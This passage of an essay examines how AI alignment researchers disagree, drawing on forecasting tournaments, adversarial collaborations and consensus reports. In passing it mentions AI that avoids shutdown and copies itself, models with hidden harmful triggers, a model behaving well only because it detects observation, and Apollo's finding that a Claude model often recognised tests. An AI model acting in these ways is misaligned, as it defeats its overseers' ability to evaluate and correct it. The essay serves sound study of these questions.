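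The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap narrowed by about a fifth, but argument caused little of that. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned learning something about the historical evidence, namely how often other species had died out after humans arose.

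The selection of participants made agreement less likely. The sceptics had stayed below 1% in the tournament, so Rosenberg and colleagues were partly choosing people who had already heard months of argument without being persuaded. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned experts who worked on it, while the concerned camp had no equivalent programme. The project was therefore a better test of whether sceptics can be persuaded than of whether concerned people can.

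### The cruxes they found

FRI and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 and longer ones on four. For each, they estimated how likely the event was and, if it happened, how likely an existential catastrophe would be. The table gives the median answers for five of the cruxes.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
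|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned camp agree that a theoretical solution to alignment should work | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
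| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |

The event in the top row was one of the best cruxes for reducing disagreement between the camps. If evaluators found these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

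Arithmetic explains part of this. Someone's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each is. Suppose a sceptic puts the overall risk at 0.1% and would raise that to 1% if some event happened, but gives the event only a 1% chance. If it doesn't happen, which the sceptic is 99% sure of, the estimate falls only to about 0.09%. Someone at 0.1% also can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because a 10% chance of holding a 1% estimate already contributes 0.1% to the average. So people who are nearly certain won't expect any test, however good, to change their minds much.

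The table also shows that the two camps would respond differently to the same news. Both gave a theoretical solution to alignment a 5% chance. If experts announced one, the concerned camp's estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, but the sceptics' would not change. Likewise, seven of the nine sceptics who answered would ignore it if the named alignment researchers changed their minds. For one pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether those researchers had changed their minds would *widen* the gap by about a tenth on average.

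For each camp, the most informative question that would be resolved by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This may be reasonable, since a trusted colleague who changes position has probably learned something. But if the colleagues all wait for one another, none of them will change their minds.

Participants disagreed about the implications of one apparently relevant crux, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. If it did, ten participants would become more worried, eight would become less worried and four wouldn't change their estimates. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close. Both camps were divided on this, so grouping participants as sceptical or concerned hid some of the important differences between them.

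### Why views barely moved

The simplest of the four explanations Rosenberg and colleagues considered was that the camps didn't understand each other. In a final survey, though, each camp summarised the other's best arguments fairly accurately, and most participants were satisfied with the other camp. The concerned camp began its own arguments with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, but a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of those arguments left this claim out. So the sceptics had learned the other camp's arguments without necessarily adopting its idea of what needed explaining.

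Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement between the camps, as the cruxes showed, but longer-term expectations explained more. Both camps thought AI would probably exceed people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic, 88% for the median concerned participant). But the median sceptic gave 2450 as the year when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median concerned participant gave 2045.

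The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a broad set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned camp gave 40%. For the period before 2100, they gave 7.6% and 35%. The camps agree less about the thousand-year risk than their similar totals suggest, because the set included extinction, a halving of the population and a severe fall in well-being, and each camp could have been worried about different outcomes.

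The last explanation Rosenberg and colleagues offered for the disagreement was a difference in worldview. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned camp reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

Readers disagreed about what to conclude from that, repeating the original dispute on a small scale. One suggested that people who predict a break with history have to use long theoretical arguments, whatever kind of evidence they usually prefer. Another replied that if such an argument fails to persuade people chosen for their skill at prediction, that strongly suggests the argument isn't good enough.

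### What later results showed

The sceptics and the concerned camp will have to wait until 2030 for answers to most of their questions. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun scoring the larger 2022 tournament, whose 169 participants included all the sceptics. As of its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

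Both superforecasters and specialists had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%.

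These results make the sceptics' slow timelines look less likely, but they don't show that the concerned camp is right about catastrophe. Someone can correctly predict that AI will become good at mathematics and still be wrong about whether it will be dangerous. Across all 38 questions, some of which covered other subjects such as climate technology, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. FRI found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat simple rules such as predicting no change.

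### A test of two theories of consciousness

Adversarial collaboration has had a more expensive trial in neuroscience, where the opponents could run an experiment instead of waiting for events. The Cogitate Consortium published the results in *Nature* in 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, playing a central part. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a certain kind of connected structure, which its supporters expect to find mainly towards the back of the brain. Supporters of the two theories agreed on an experiment, their predictions and how to interpret possible results. Laboratories committed to neither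 theory collected the data. The 256 participants looked at pictures, such as faces and objects, for different lengths of time while researchers recorded their brain activity in three ways.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | What the consortium found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the picture? | The back of the brain is enough | The prefrontal cortex has it too | The prefrontal cortex had some of it, but not all |
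| When is there activity? | For as long as the picture is visible | In a burst when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity lasted at the back, and the second burst was mostly missing |
| Which areas act in step? | Areas at the back, continuously | Front and back, briefly | No lasting link within the back, but some linking of front and back |

Both theories made some correct predictions, and both failed on a point their supporters had named in advance. This is close to the best outcome the protocol can produce, yet neither side gave up. A defender of the workspace theory can argue, for example, that viewers needn't consciously notice a picture disappearing, so the missing second burst proves little.

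People who had taken no part also joined the argument. In September 2023, three months after the consortium announced its first results, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. One of their objections was that the experiment had tested predictions that didn't follow from the theory's central claims. If supporters agree on a prediction that their theory doesn't require, and it comes true, the theory gets undeserved credit.

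The project took about seven years from the first planning meeting to the paper and had a reported budget of around $5 million. Its participants already agreed on what to measure and had reliable instruments. Alignment researchers would have to agree on measures before they could start, and after seven years the AI systems they had planned to test would be long out of date.

### Alignment's own exchanges

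Alignment researchers have mostly argued in less structured ways than adversarial collaboration. In late 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) held a series of long written conversations and published the transcripts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and thought alignment extremely hard, argued with more hopeful researchers such as Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano. He and Ngo discussed whether any system capable enough to prevent a disaster would itself be dangerous, while he and Christiano discussed whether AI would progress smoothly or in sudden jumps.

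The transcripts show newcomers how two serious people can look at the same evidence and pose the problem differently. But the conversations had no neutral arbiter, no experiment that both sides had agreed on and no joint paper on the outcome. They did produce one clear prediction, about whether an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more, so the gold-level results in July 2025 favoured Yudkowsky by at least two to one. Someone who had trusted both equally on the pace of progress should now trust Yudkowsky about twice as much as Christiano on that question. The result has little bearing on their larger dispute, which was about how hard alignment is.

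Other researchers have tried to map the assumptions behind different views. Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019) is a diagram that connects disputed claims to the research agendas that depend on them. A later project, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, developed the idea into a model in which people could enter their own probabilities. Two researchers can use these maps to find where they disagree, which is the first thing an adversarial collaboration needs. The maps don't bring opponents together or test anything. Whoever draws a map also chooses its concepts, so a researcher who rejects those concepts may not find their own view on it.

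Late in 2025, members of two groups who disagree about the future of AI published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly become superhuman. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change society gradually, over decades, as earlier technologies did. The two sides agreed, among other things, that alignment is unsolved, that companies should be more open about their systems, and that a secret and very rapid acceleration of AI research would be bad.

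They also agreed that if AI able to match people at everything arrived soon, it would not be a normal technology. That makes part of the clash between their worldviews a question of timing. But the statement had no arbiter, recorded no competing predictions and proposed no test. It set out what the two groups shared, while the protocol begins with what opponents dispute. The statement is useful to a government that wants to know which policies both groups support, but less useful for keeping framings apart, because a reader could conclude that little disagreement remains.

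### Settling a dispute or keeping it alive

People who recommend adversarial collaboration want different things from it. The forum post *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* describes the aim as reaching a joint belief. Mellers and colleagues considered their collaboration a success even though its participants disagreed at the end. They wanted surprising results, good discussion and new testable hypotheses.

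Zollman's ideal of transient diversity suggests that adversarial collaboration need not threaten framing pluralism, even when it aims for agreement, because the ideal requires variety to end once researchers have tested the alternatives properly. A collaboration helps if it ends a dispute for good reasons, though ending one too soon does harm.

A single mistaken study could lead researchers to abandon a framing too early, as in ulcer research, and a mistaken study that both sides had signed would be even harder to ignore. The rule that each side may propose another experiment gives some protection, as does having people outside the collaboration repeat the work. Funders would be unwise to stop supporting a framing after one joint test.

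The method can also preserve framings, because it makes each side describe its view precisely enough for an opponent to test. For example, Baines and colleagues found that a small share of contrary examples largely undid a model's training on the trading charter. Suppose, using invented figures, that before the experiment a believer in Adversaria had given this outcome a 70% chance and a believer in Basinland had given it 20%. A newcomer who thought the two views equally likely should then move to 78% in favour of Adversaria. A committed believer in Basinland, who had given Adversaria only a 5% chance, should move to 16%.

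Both would be updating correctly, yet the newcomer would change position far more. The people who learn most from an adversarial collaboration may therefore be those who haven't joined a school yet. Judging the collaboration by whether its participants changed their minds, as critics of FRI's project might, misses much of its value. The newcomer also gets a description of each framing by someone who believes it, along with a record of how well its predictions did, a combination mentors rarely provide.

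However, a collaboration between two schools will neglect any others. The consortium's experiment drew attention to two theories of consciousness, and part of the anger afterwards came from researchers who thought one of them didn't deserve it. A well-publicised contest between Adversaria and Basinland could likewise lead newcomers to believe that alignment has exactly two framings. Someone who thinks the real problem is building a good relationship between people and AI would have no part in designing the test.

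Finding a neutral arbiter would also be difficult. Alignment is a small field. Most people who understand the arguments have already taken a position, and many depend on the same few funders. FRI's staff were more neutral because they came from outside alignment, but they relied on Open Philanthropy to suggest who could represent one side. A statistician or philosopher of science might be enough, since they could keep the records and enforce the deadlines even if they couldn't judge the technical arguments.

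### When no experiment would satisfy both sides

The protocol assumes that opponents can agree on a test. Alignment researchers may not be able to, because much of their disagreement is about systems that don't exist yet. Irving expects something to break between human-level and superhuman systems. If a safety method works on every current model, he can reply that the break hasn't come yet. If it fails, someone who expects good behaviour to generalise can reply that a more capable model would have understood, as Reed suggested about Sparrow. Both replies are reasonable, so neither result would help settle the dispute.

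Opponents might do better to test whether safety methods that work on weaker systems also work on stronger ones. They could study a method on the smaller models in an existing series and record how well they expect it to work on the larger ones before anyone sees the results. Repeated failures at the next size up would be evidence against the view that safety methods generalise, while consistent success would support it. Because the experiment would not directly test superhuman systems, both sides would have to agree beforehand how much weight to give the result.

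Agreeing on a measure can be an achievement in itself. Political psychologists disagree about whether people on the right hold their beliefs more rigidly than others. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, 2025), opponents in this debate tested three hypotheses on 6,181 people. Rigidity can mean many things, so they had to settle on one definition before collecting data, and they chose a failure to revise beliefs in line with evidence.

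An agreed measure can hide a disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that participants might read the same crux differently. Asked whether, by 2030, an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may imagine a system defying governments, while a sceptic imagines a trivial incident that technically qualifies. They could both predict "yes" and learn nothing about each other's views. Giving several concrete examples of what would and wouldn't count should reduce the problem.

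When opponents disagree about what counts as success, they can at least test whether they understand each other's standards. They could choose twenty published alignment results they expect to disagree about. Each side would privately mark whether it thinks each result makes advanced AI safer, then guess the other side's marks. If those marks divided evenly, someone guessing at random would get fifteen or more right only about 2% of the time. This is a stricter test than asking for a summary, because people can repeat an argument without knowing what it implies about a new case.

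The two sides could then look for the source of their dispute in the results they marked differently. If one of those results involved the training method that removes most of a model's deception, they could ask an arbiter to search for the deception that remained. The believer in Adversaria would have to say beforehand what kind of search, if any, would be thorough enough.

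## What several framings cost a field in coordination

When two schools can't agree on a test, everyone else in the field has to read papers in two vocabularies and build tools for two sets of questions, and still needs one answer about whether a company should release a model. In the example of sixty researchers, backing two framings stopped being worthwhile once coordination took up about 20 researchers' worth of effort, or a third of everyone's time. If each person spent one day in five following the other group's work, the community would lose 12 researchers' worth of effort, and backing both framings would still be worthwhile. No study appears to have measured how much effort this coordination takes in alignment research.

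### One word with two meanings

Researchers who use different framings have to explain even what they mean by "alignment". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers define the word in many ways, some of them incompatible. A common definition requires a system's goals, values and behaviour to match what its creators or operators intended. But scientists don't know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so a lot of research is only about whether a system behaves as intended.

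Suppose a model behaves well in every test because it detects that it is being observed. Someone who defines alignment by behaviour would read the results as evidence that the model is aligned, while someone who defines it by goals could think the model is badly misaligned and see its good behaviour as part of the problem. Two papers that report better alignment can therefore be using the word in different senses, and a reader may not think to check which sense each one uses.

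Song and colleagues dealt with this by printing a glossary of 15 terms, without claiming that their definitions were better than anyone else's. A shared glossary saves more work as the number of schools grows. Eight schools must reconcile 28 pairs of vocabularies if they translate directly between one another, but only eight if each translates into a common vocabulary. The common vocabulary still has to settle borderline cases. For example, an external filter that blocks questions about bioweapons could count as part of a system's design or as a control on it, depending on what people include in "the system".

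### Duplicated tools and results that don't add up

Some research tools are useful under any framing. One example is "model organisms", AI models built with a deliberate flaw, such as a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, so that any team can check whether its safety method finds the flaw. Another is secure facilities for outside evaluators. Ideally, according to Song and colleagues, these would prevent the evaluators from directly accessing the model's parameters and the developer from seeing which tests they ran. Every school building its own version of these tools would be wasteful. But a benchmark that counts how often a model deceives people is of little use to someone who wants to limit what deception can achieve, so that person has to build another.

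Some duplication is worthwhile. In Anthropic's August study, one method would have looked like a success if the researchers had used only one prompt injection benchmark. Benchmarks also become less informative over time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes a steady turnover in which researchers introduce new benchmarks, developers game them, and models soon score too high for the results to be useful.

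The lack of a common measure probably does more harm than the duplicated tools. Suppose ten teams each run 100 trials to estimate how often a model deceives people after a certain kind of training, and the true rate is about half. Each team's estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If they all measured deception the same way, they could pool the trials and cut the error to 1.6 points. But if one team counts false statements, another looks for hidden goals and a third reads the model's internal activity, the field has several imprecise answers to different questions.

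Song and colleagues think that ways of measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. They cite work in which the results of evaluating AI systems' values varied widely with simple features of the experiment. A common measure would help, but if it were wrong, every team using it would get precise but wrong results.

### Decisions that can't wait for agreement

A company must either release a model or withhold it, even if rival framings of alignment support different choices. Developers already base major decisions on risk thresholds, the levels of risk that call for action. A model that could substantially help people carry out cyberattacks might cross one. If a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it can't take them back.

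Experts disagree widely about some of the risks these decisions are supposed to control. Song and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report, which found that some experts consider a loss of control over AI within several years implausible, some consider it likely, and others give it a modest probability but think its severity warrants attention.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) describes a more specific case, in which a model could do extreme harm but generally avoids it in controlled tests, and asks what could make a developer comfortable deploying it widely. Anthropic admits that many of the relevant questions about a model's tendencies are vague or ill-defined, even though deployment decisions may depend on them.

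A field with a single framing would answer faster whether a model should be released, though not necessarily correctly. But if the field can't answer at all, the company that wants to release the model makes the decision.

### The case for convergence

Kuhn thought that scientists gain a great deal when they stop arguing about fundamentals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he held that one function of a paradigm is to supply puzzles for scientists to solve, and he called this puzzle-solving normal science. The study guide *Thomas Kuhn's Structure of Scientific Revolutions* quotes a passage saying that by concentrating on a few obscure problems, scientists investigate part of nature "in a detail and depth that would otherwise be unimaginable".

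In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn accepted that normal science rarely aims at surprises. When Charles-Augustin de Coulomb measured the force between electric charges, several of his contemporaries had already predicted what he would find. Kuhn thought such results still mattered to scientists because they add to the "scope and precision" with which a paradigm applies. Precision also helps scientists discover that a paradigm is wrong, since they can recognise an anomaly only if they know what to expect.

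Wen and colleagues' nine agents could build on each other's findings because they all worked on the same task and were scored the same way. If each had posed the problem differently, they would have had much less to share.

Convergence can also save time. Suppose a framing takes 180 researcher-years to develop before anyone can tell whether it works. If sixty researchers all start on framing A, they find out in three years, and if A fails, they can move to framing B and test it by the end of year six. If they split evenly from the start, they get both answers at the end of year six, which is three years later for A and no sooner for B. If the field has only five years, working on A first still shows whether A works, while splitting evenly answers neither question.

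This example favours convergence more than the earlier one because it assumes that the sixtieth researcher speeds up the work as much as the first. It also assumes that everyone recognises when A has failed and is willing to move. Doctors studying ulcers misjudged this and gave up on the right theory. In alignment, people working within a framing judge it by its own measure of success, so they may not notice that it has failed.

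Still, time pressure is a strong argument for coordinating on risks that are already here. Bengio and colleagues want shared priorities because AI capabilities and use are growing faster than people's ability to measure and manage the risks. They think a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years. They judge the science on AI-generated sexual abuse imagery comparatively mature, and say that progress now depends on standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users can't easily remove. Reframing that problem would probably help less than persuading more companies to use the same filters and detection tools.

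### How much variety the lists of priorities allow

Anthropic compiled its recommendations by asking members of its Alignment Science team to describe open problems they thought were important. It then sorted the answers into categories such as evaluating alignment, understanding what happens inside models, and supervising systems smarter than people. It calls the result a "tasting menu" and doesn't claim it is comprehensive.

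Someone who believes in Adversaria could pick AI control from Anthropic's list and study whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe even if a model tried to cause one. Someone who believes in Basinland could study how a model's persona affects its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. But Anthropic chose the whole list by asking what research people can do today that AI developers will find useful for making future systems safe. The list has no heading for the view that developers should build a fundamentally different kind of system, or none at all.

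The Singapore Consensus leaves more room for rival framings. A planning committee drafted it from the International AI Safety Report and existing research agendas, including those of UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI. More than 100 people from 11 countries then discussed it at a conference in April 2025, and participants commented on it over several rounds. The contributors included Malo Bourgon of MIRI, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which works on AI control, and David Dalrymple, who advocates AI systems with safety guarantees.

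Their document covers ordinary training methods, systems with little agency, systems limited to a narrow subject, and systems designed so that engineers can guarantee they meet a specification. It still frames the problem as safety engineering, in which people specify what a system should do, build it, and verify that it does so. Someone who wants a good relationship between people and AI systems may object to the idea of a specification. The authors also left out policy research and looked for broad consensus, which makes it hard for a framing with few supporters to be included.

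But the list can change. The 2025 version treated society's ability to withstand AI failures as a small part of controlling AI systems. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues made it one of four main areas, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention wasn't enough. Helping society cope with harmful models could now also count as a solution, alongside building models that do no harm. Events seem to have brought that framing into the consensus, which doesn't help people whose framing concerns a disaster that hasn't happened.

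Bengio and colleagues hope their list will inform research funding, though neither list is binding. Even a list meant to include everyone could narrow the field if funders treated it as complete. No study appears to have checked whether either list has changed the variety of framings researchers pursue.

### Fragmented fields and crowded ones

Balietti, Mäs and Helbing (2015), in *On Disciplinary Fragmentation and Scientific Progress*, asked why divided disciplines such as sociology seem to progress more slowly than physics. They simulated 100 scientists looking for the correct answer to one question. Each scientist's current answer is a moving point on a plane, and the correct answer, at the centre, pulls everyone towards it. Scientists also adjust their direction to match the average direction of those within a certain distance, called the interaction radius, and random noise pushes them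 off course.

The scientists started at random points in a square with sides of length 1. When the radius was at least 0.15, they almost always agreed on a position close to the truth within 2,000 steps. With a smaller radius, they formed separate schools that stayed further from the truth. At a radius of 0.03, the number of schools also depended on how strongly scientists influenced their neighbours. Very weak influence left an average of 30.2 schools, and influence ten times as strong left 15.9.

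To separate cause from effect, Balietti and colleagues ran simulations that began with between one and 15 schools at equal distances from the truth. They measured how long it took for 75% of the scientists to come within 0.05 of the truth. It took longer with more schools, especially when the radius was small. Starting closer to the truth had hardly any effect on how divided the scientists later became. In this model, fragmentation is therefore a cause of slow progress rather than a result of it.

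Schools moved closer to the truth and merged more often when individuals sometimes strayed from their school's direction. Fields also did better when scientists took account of people whose views were far from their own. Balietti and colleagues' remedy for fragmentation is therefore more contact between schools and more tolerance of deviation within them, rather than a single approach for everyone.

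Balietti and colleagues' model makes convergence look safer than it is. It has one true answer, and the truth pulls hardest on the scientists furthest from it, so a community can't be drawn towards an attractive mistake as it can in Zollman's model. Their measure of progress also requires most scientists to be near the truth. If one school in five found the answer and the rest didn't follow, that would count as a failure, although a field might need only one school to succeed. They acknowledge that other assumptions could change the results and that nobody has tested the predictions on real disciplines.

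In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) found the opposite danger in real publications, where attention in larger fields stayed on the same famous work. They analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, and compared years when a subject produced few papers with years when it produced many. The correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's rose from 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in one with 100,000.

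They also measured disruption, which is high when later papers cite a paper without citing the work it built on. The table gives their estimates.

| Papers published in the field that year | Papers that disrupt earlier work more than they develop it | Papers among the most disruptive 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers and reviewers understand a new paper by relating it to work they already know, so authors have a reason to stay close to that work. New ideas also arrive too fast for any one to gain attention gradually.

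The study is observational, and Chu and Evans raise another explanation in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. New fields may explore various directions until they settle on a fruitful set of ideas, which then helps them grow. This is close to Kuhn's account, and it would make the stable list of classics a sign of success. Field size still mattered when Chu and Evans accounted for the passage of time, but they could not rule out other causes.

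Neither study measures framings. In Balietti and colleagues' study, the scientists disagree about the answer to a question they all accept. Chu and Evans count citations, but two alignment researchers can cite the same classic paper and pose the problem differently, or share a framing without citing the same papers.

Alignment is probably closer to the small end of Chu and Evans's range, since people have put only a few thousand person-years into it. Schools that ignore each other are therefore likely to be the more pressing danger for now. That could change, even with no new researchers, if AI agents begin to write papers faster than people can read them.

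### Making disagreement cheaper

Irving and Lau advise writing problems in the language of other disciplines, which should leave newcomers with less translating to do. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* adds the condition that each formal version of a problem should come with a statement of what it captures and what it misses. For example, a learning theorist might study ideal Bayesian inference, which real training methods only approximate. A result about the ideal is still useful to people who know about the gap. The Alignment Project's many applications show that academics will respond to problems written for them, but nobody has tested whether they understand those problems better or keep their own framings for longer.

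Researchers can also map where partial results fit together. Irving and Lau give the example of scalable oversight and methods that examine a model's internals. In scalable oversight, AI systems help people judge work too complex for them to check directly, and developers train a model on those judgements. The model may still learn a shortcut that fails in new situations. Methods that examine the model's internals might detect the shortcut, but they need people to judge which behaviour is good or bad. A map would show what each method needs from the others, so that one method's partial success could make up for another's failure.

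Evidence for mapping is thin and indirect. Balietti and colleagues' simulated scientists did better when influence reached further, and Anthropic's agents scored lower in a single run without the forum where they shared results, but neither study tested a map. Someone also has to keep the map up to date, and a result that makes sense only within an unusual framing may not fit on it.

Stating the assumptions behind a result takes less work. Cryptographers routinely prove that a code is secure *if* a certain mathematical problem is hard, so people who disagree about whether it is hard can still use the proof. Bengio and colleagues similarly recommend that reports on AI evaluations describe the system, the test, what counted as success, and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a real risk.

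The assumptions behind an evaluation can matter more than its score. When Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Bengio and colleagues report that Apollo decided its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's actual alignment. If an evaluator states the assumption that a model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, a believer in Adversaria can reject that assumption and still use the rest of the report. Such statements take only a few paragraphs, though no experiment seems to have tested whether they help opposing schools build on each other's results.

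People can sometimes agree on a decision without agreeing on theory. Anthropic distinguishes three grounds for believing that a model won't cause a catastrophe: it lacks the ability, it is sufficiently aligned, or safeguards would stop it even if it tried. A believer in Adversaria may distrust any claim about alignment but still approve a release given good evidence that the model is too weak to do serious harm. A believer in Basinland could approve the same release on evidence of either alignment or weakness.

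Rules that take effect only if a particular event happens are even easier to agree on. One crux in the Forecasting Research Institute's project was whether evaluators would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Suppose a rule required developers to pause if evaluators found this. The median sceptic in the project would expect the rule to force a pause only one time in a hundred, and the concerned participants would get protection in the case that worried them. Both could accept the rule without agreeing on the odds.

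Regulators and AI companies already use risk thresholds of this kind, which shows that organisations with different views can adopt such rules, but not that the rules lead to better decisions. The thresholds also leave room for dispute about the burden of proof. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk that people will misuse their models to make biological weapons. Those models would pass under a rule that restricts models only once tests demonstrate the danger, but not under one that restricts them until tests exclude it. The two camps would have to choose between these rules before seeing the results, and each could then design some of the tests.
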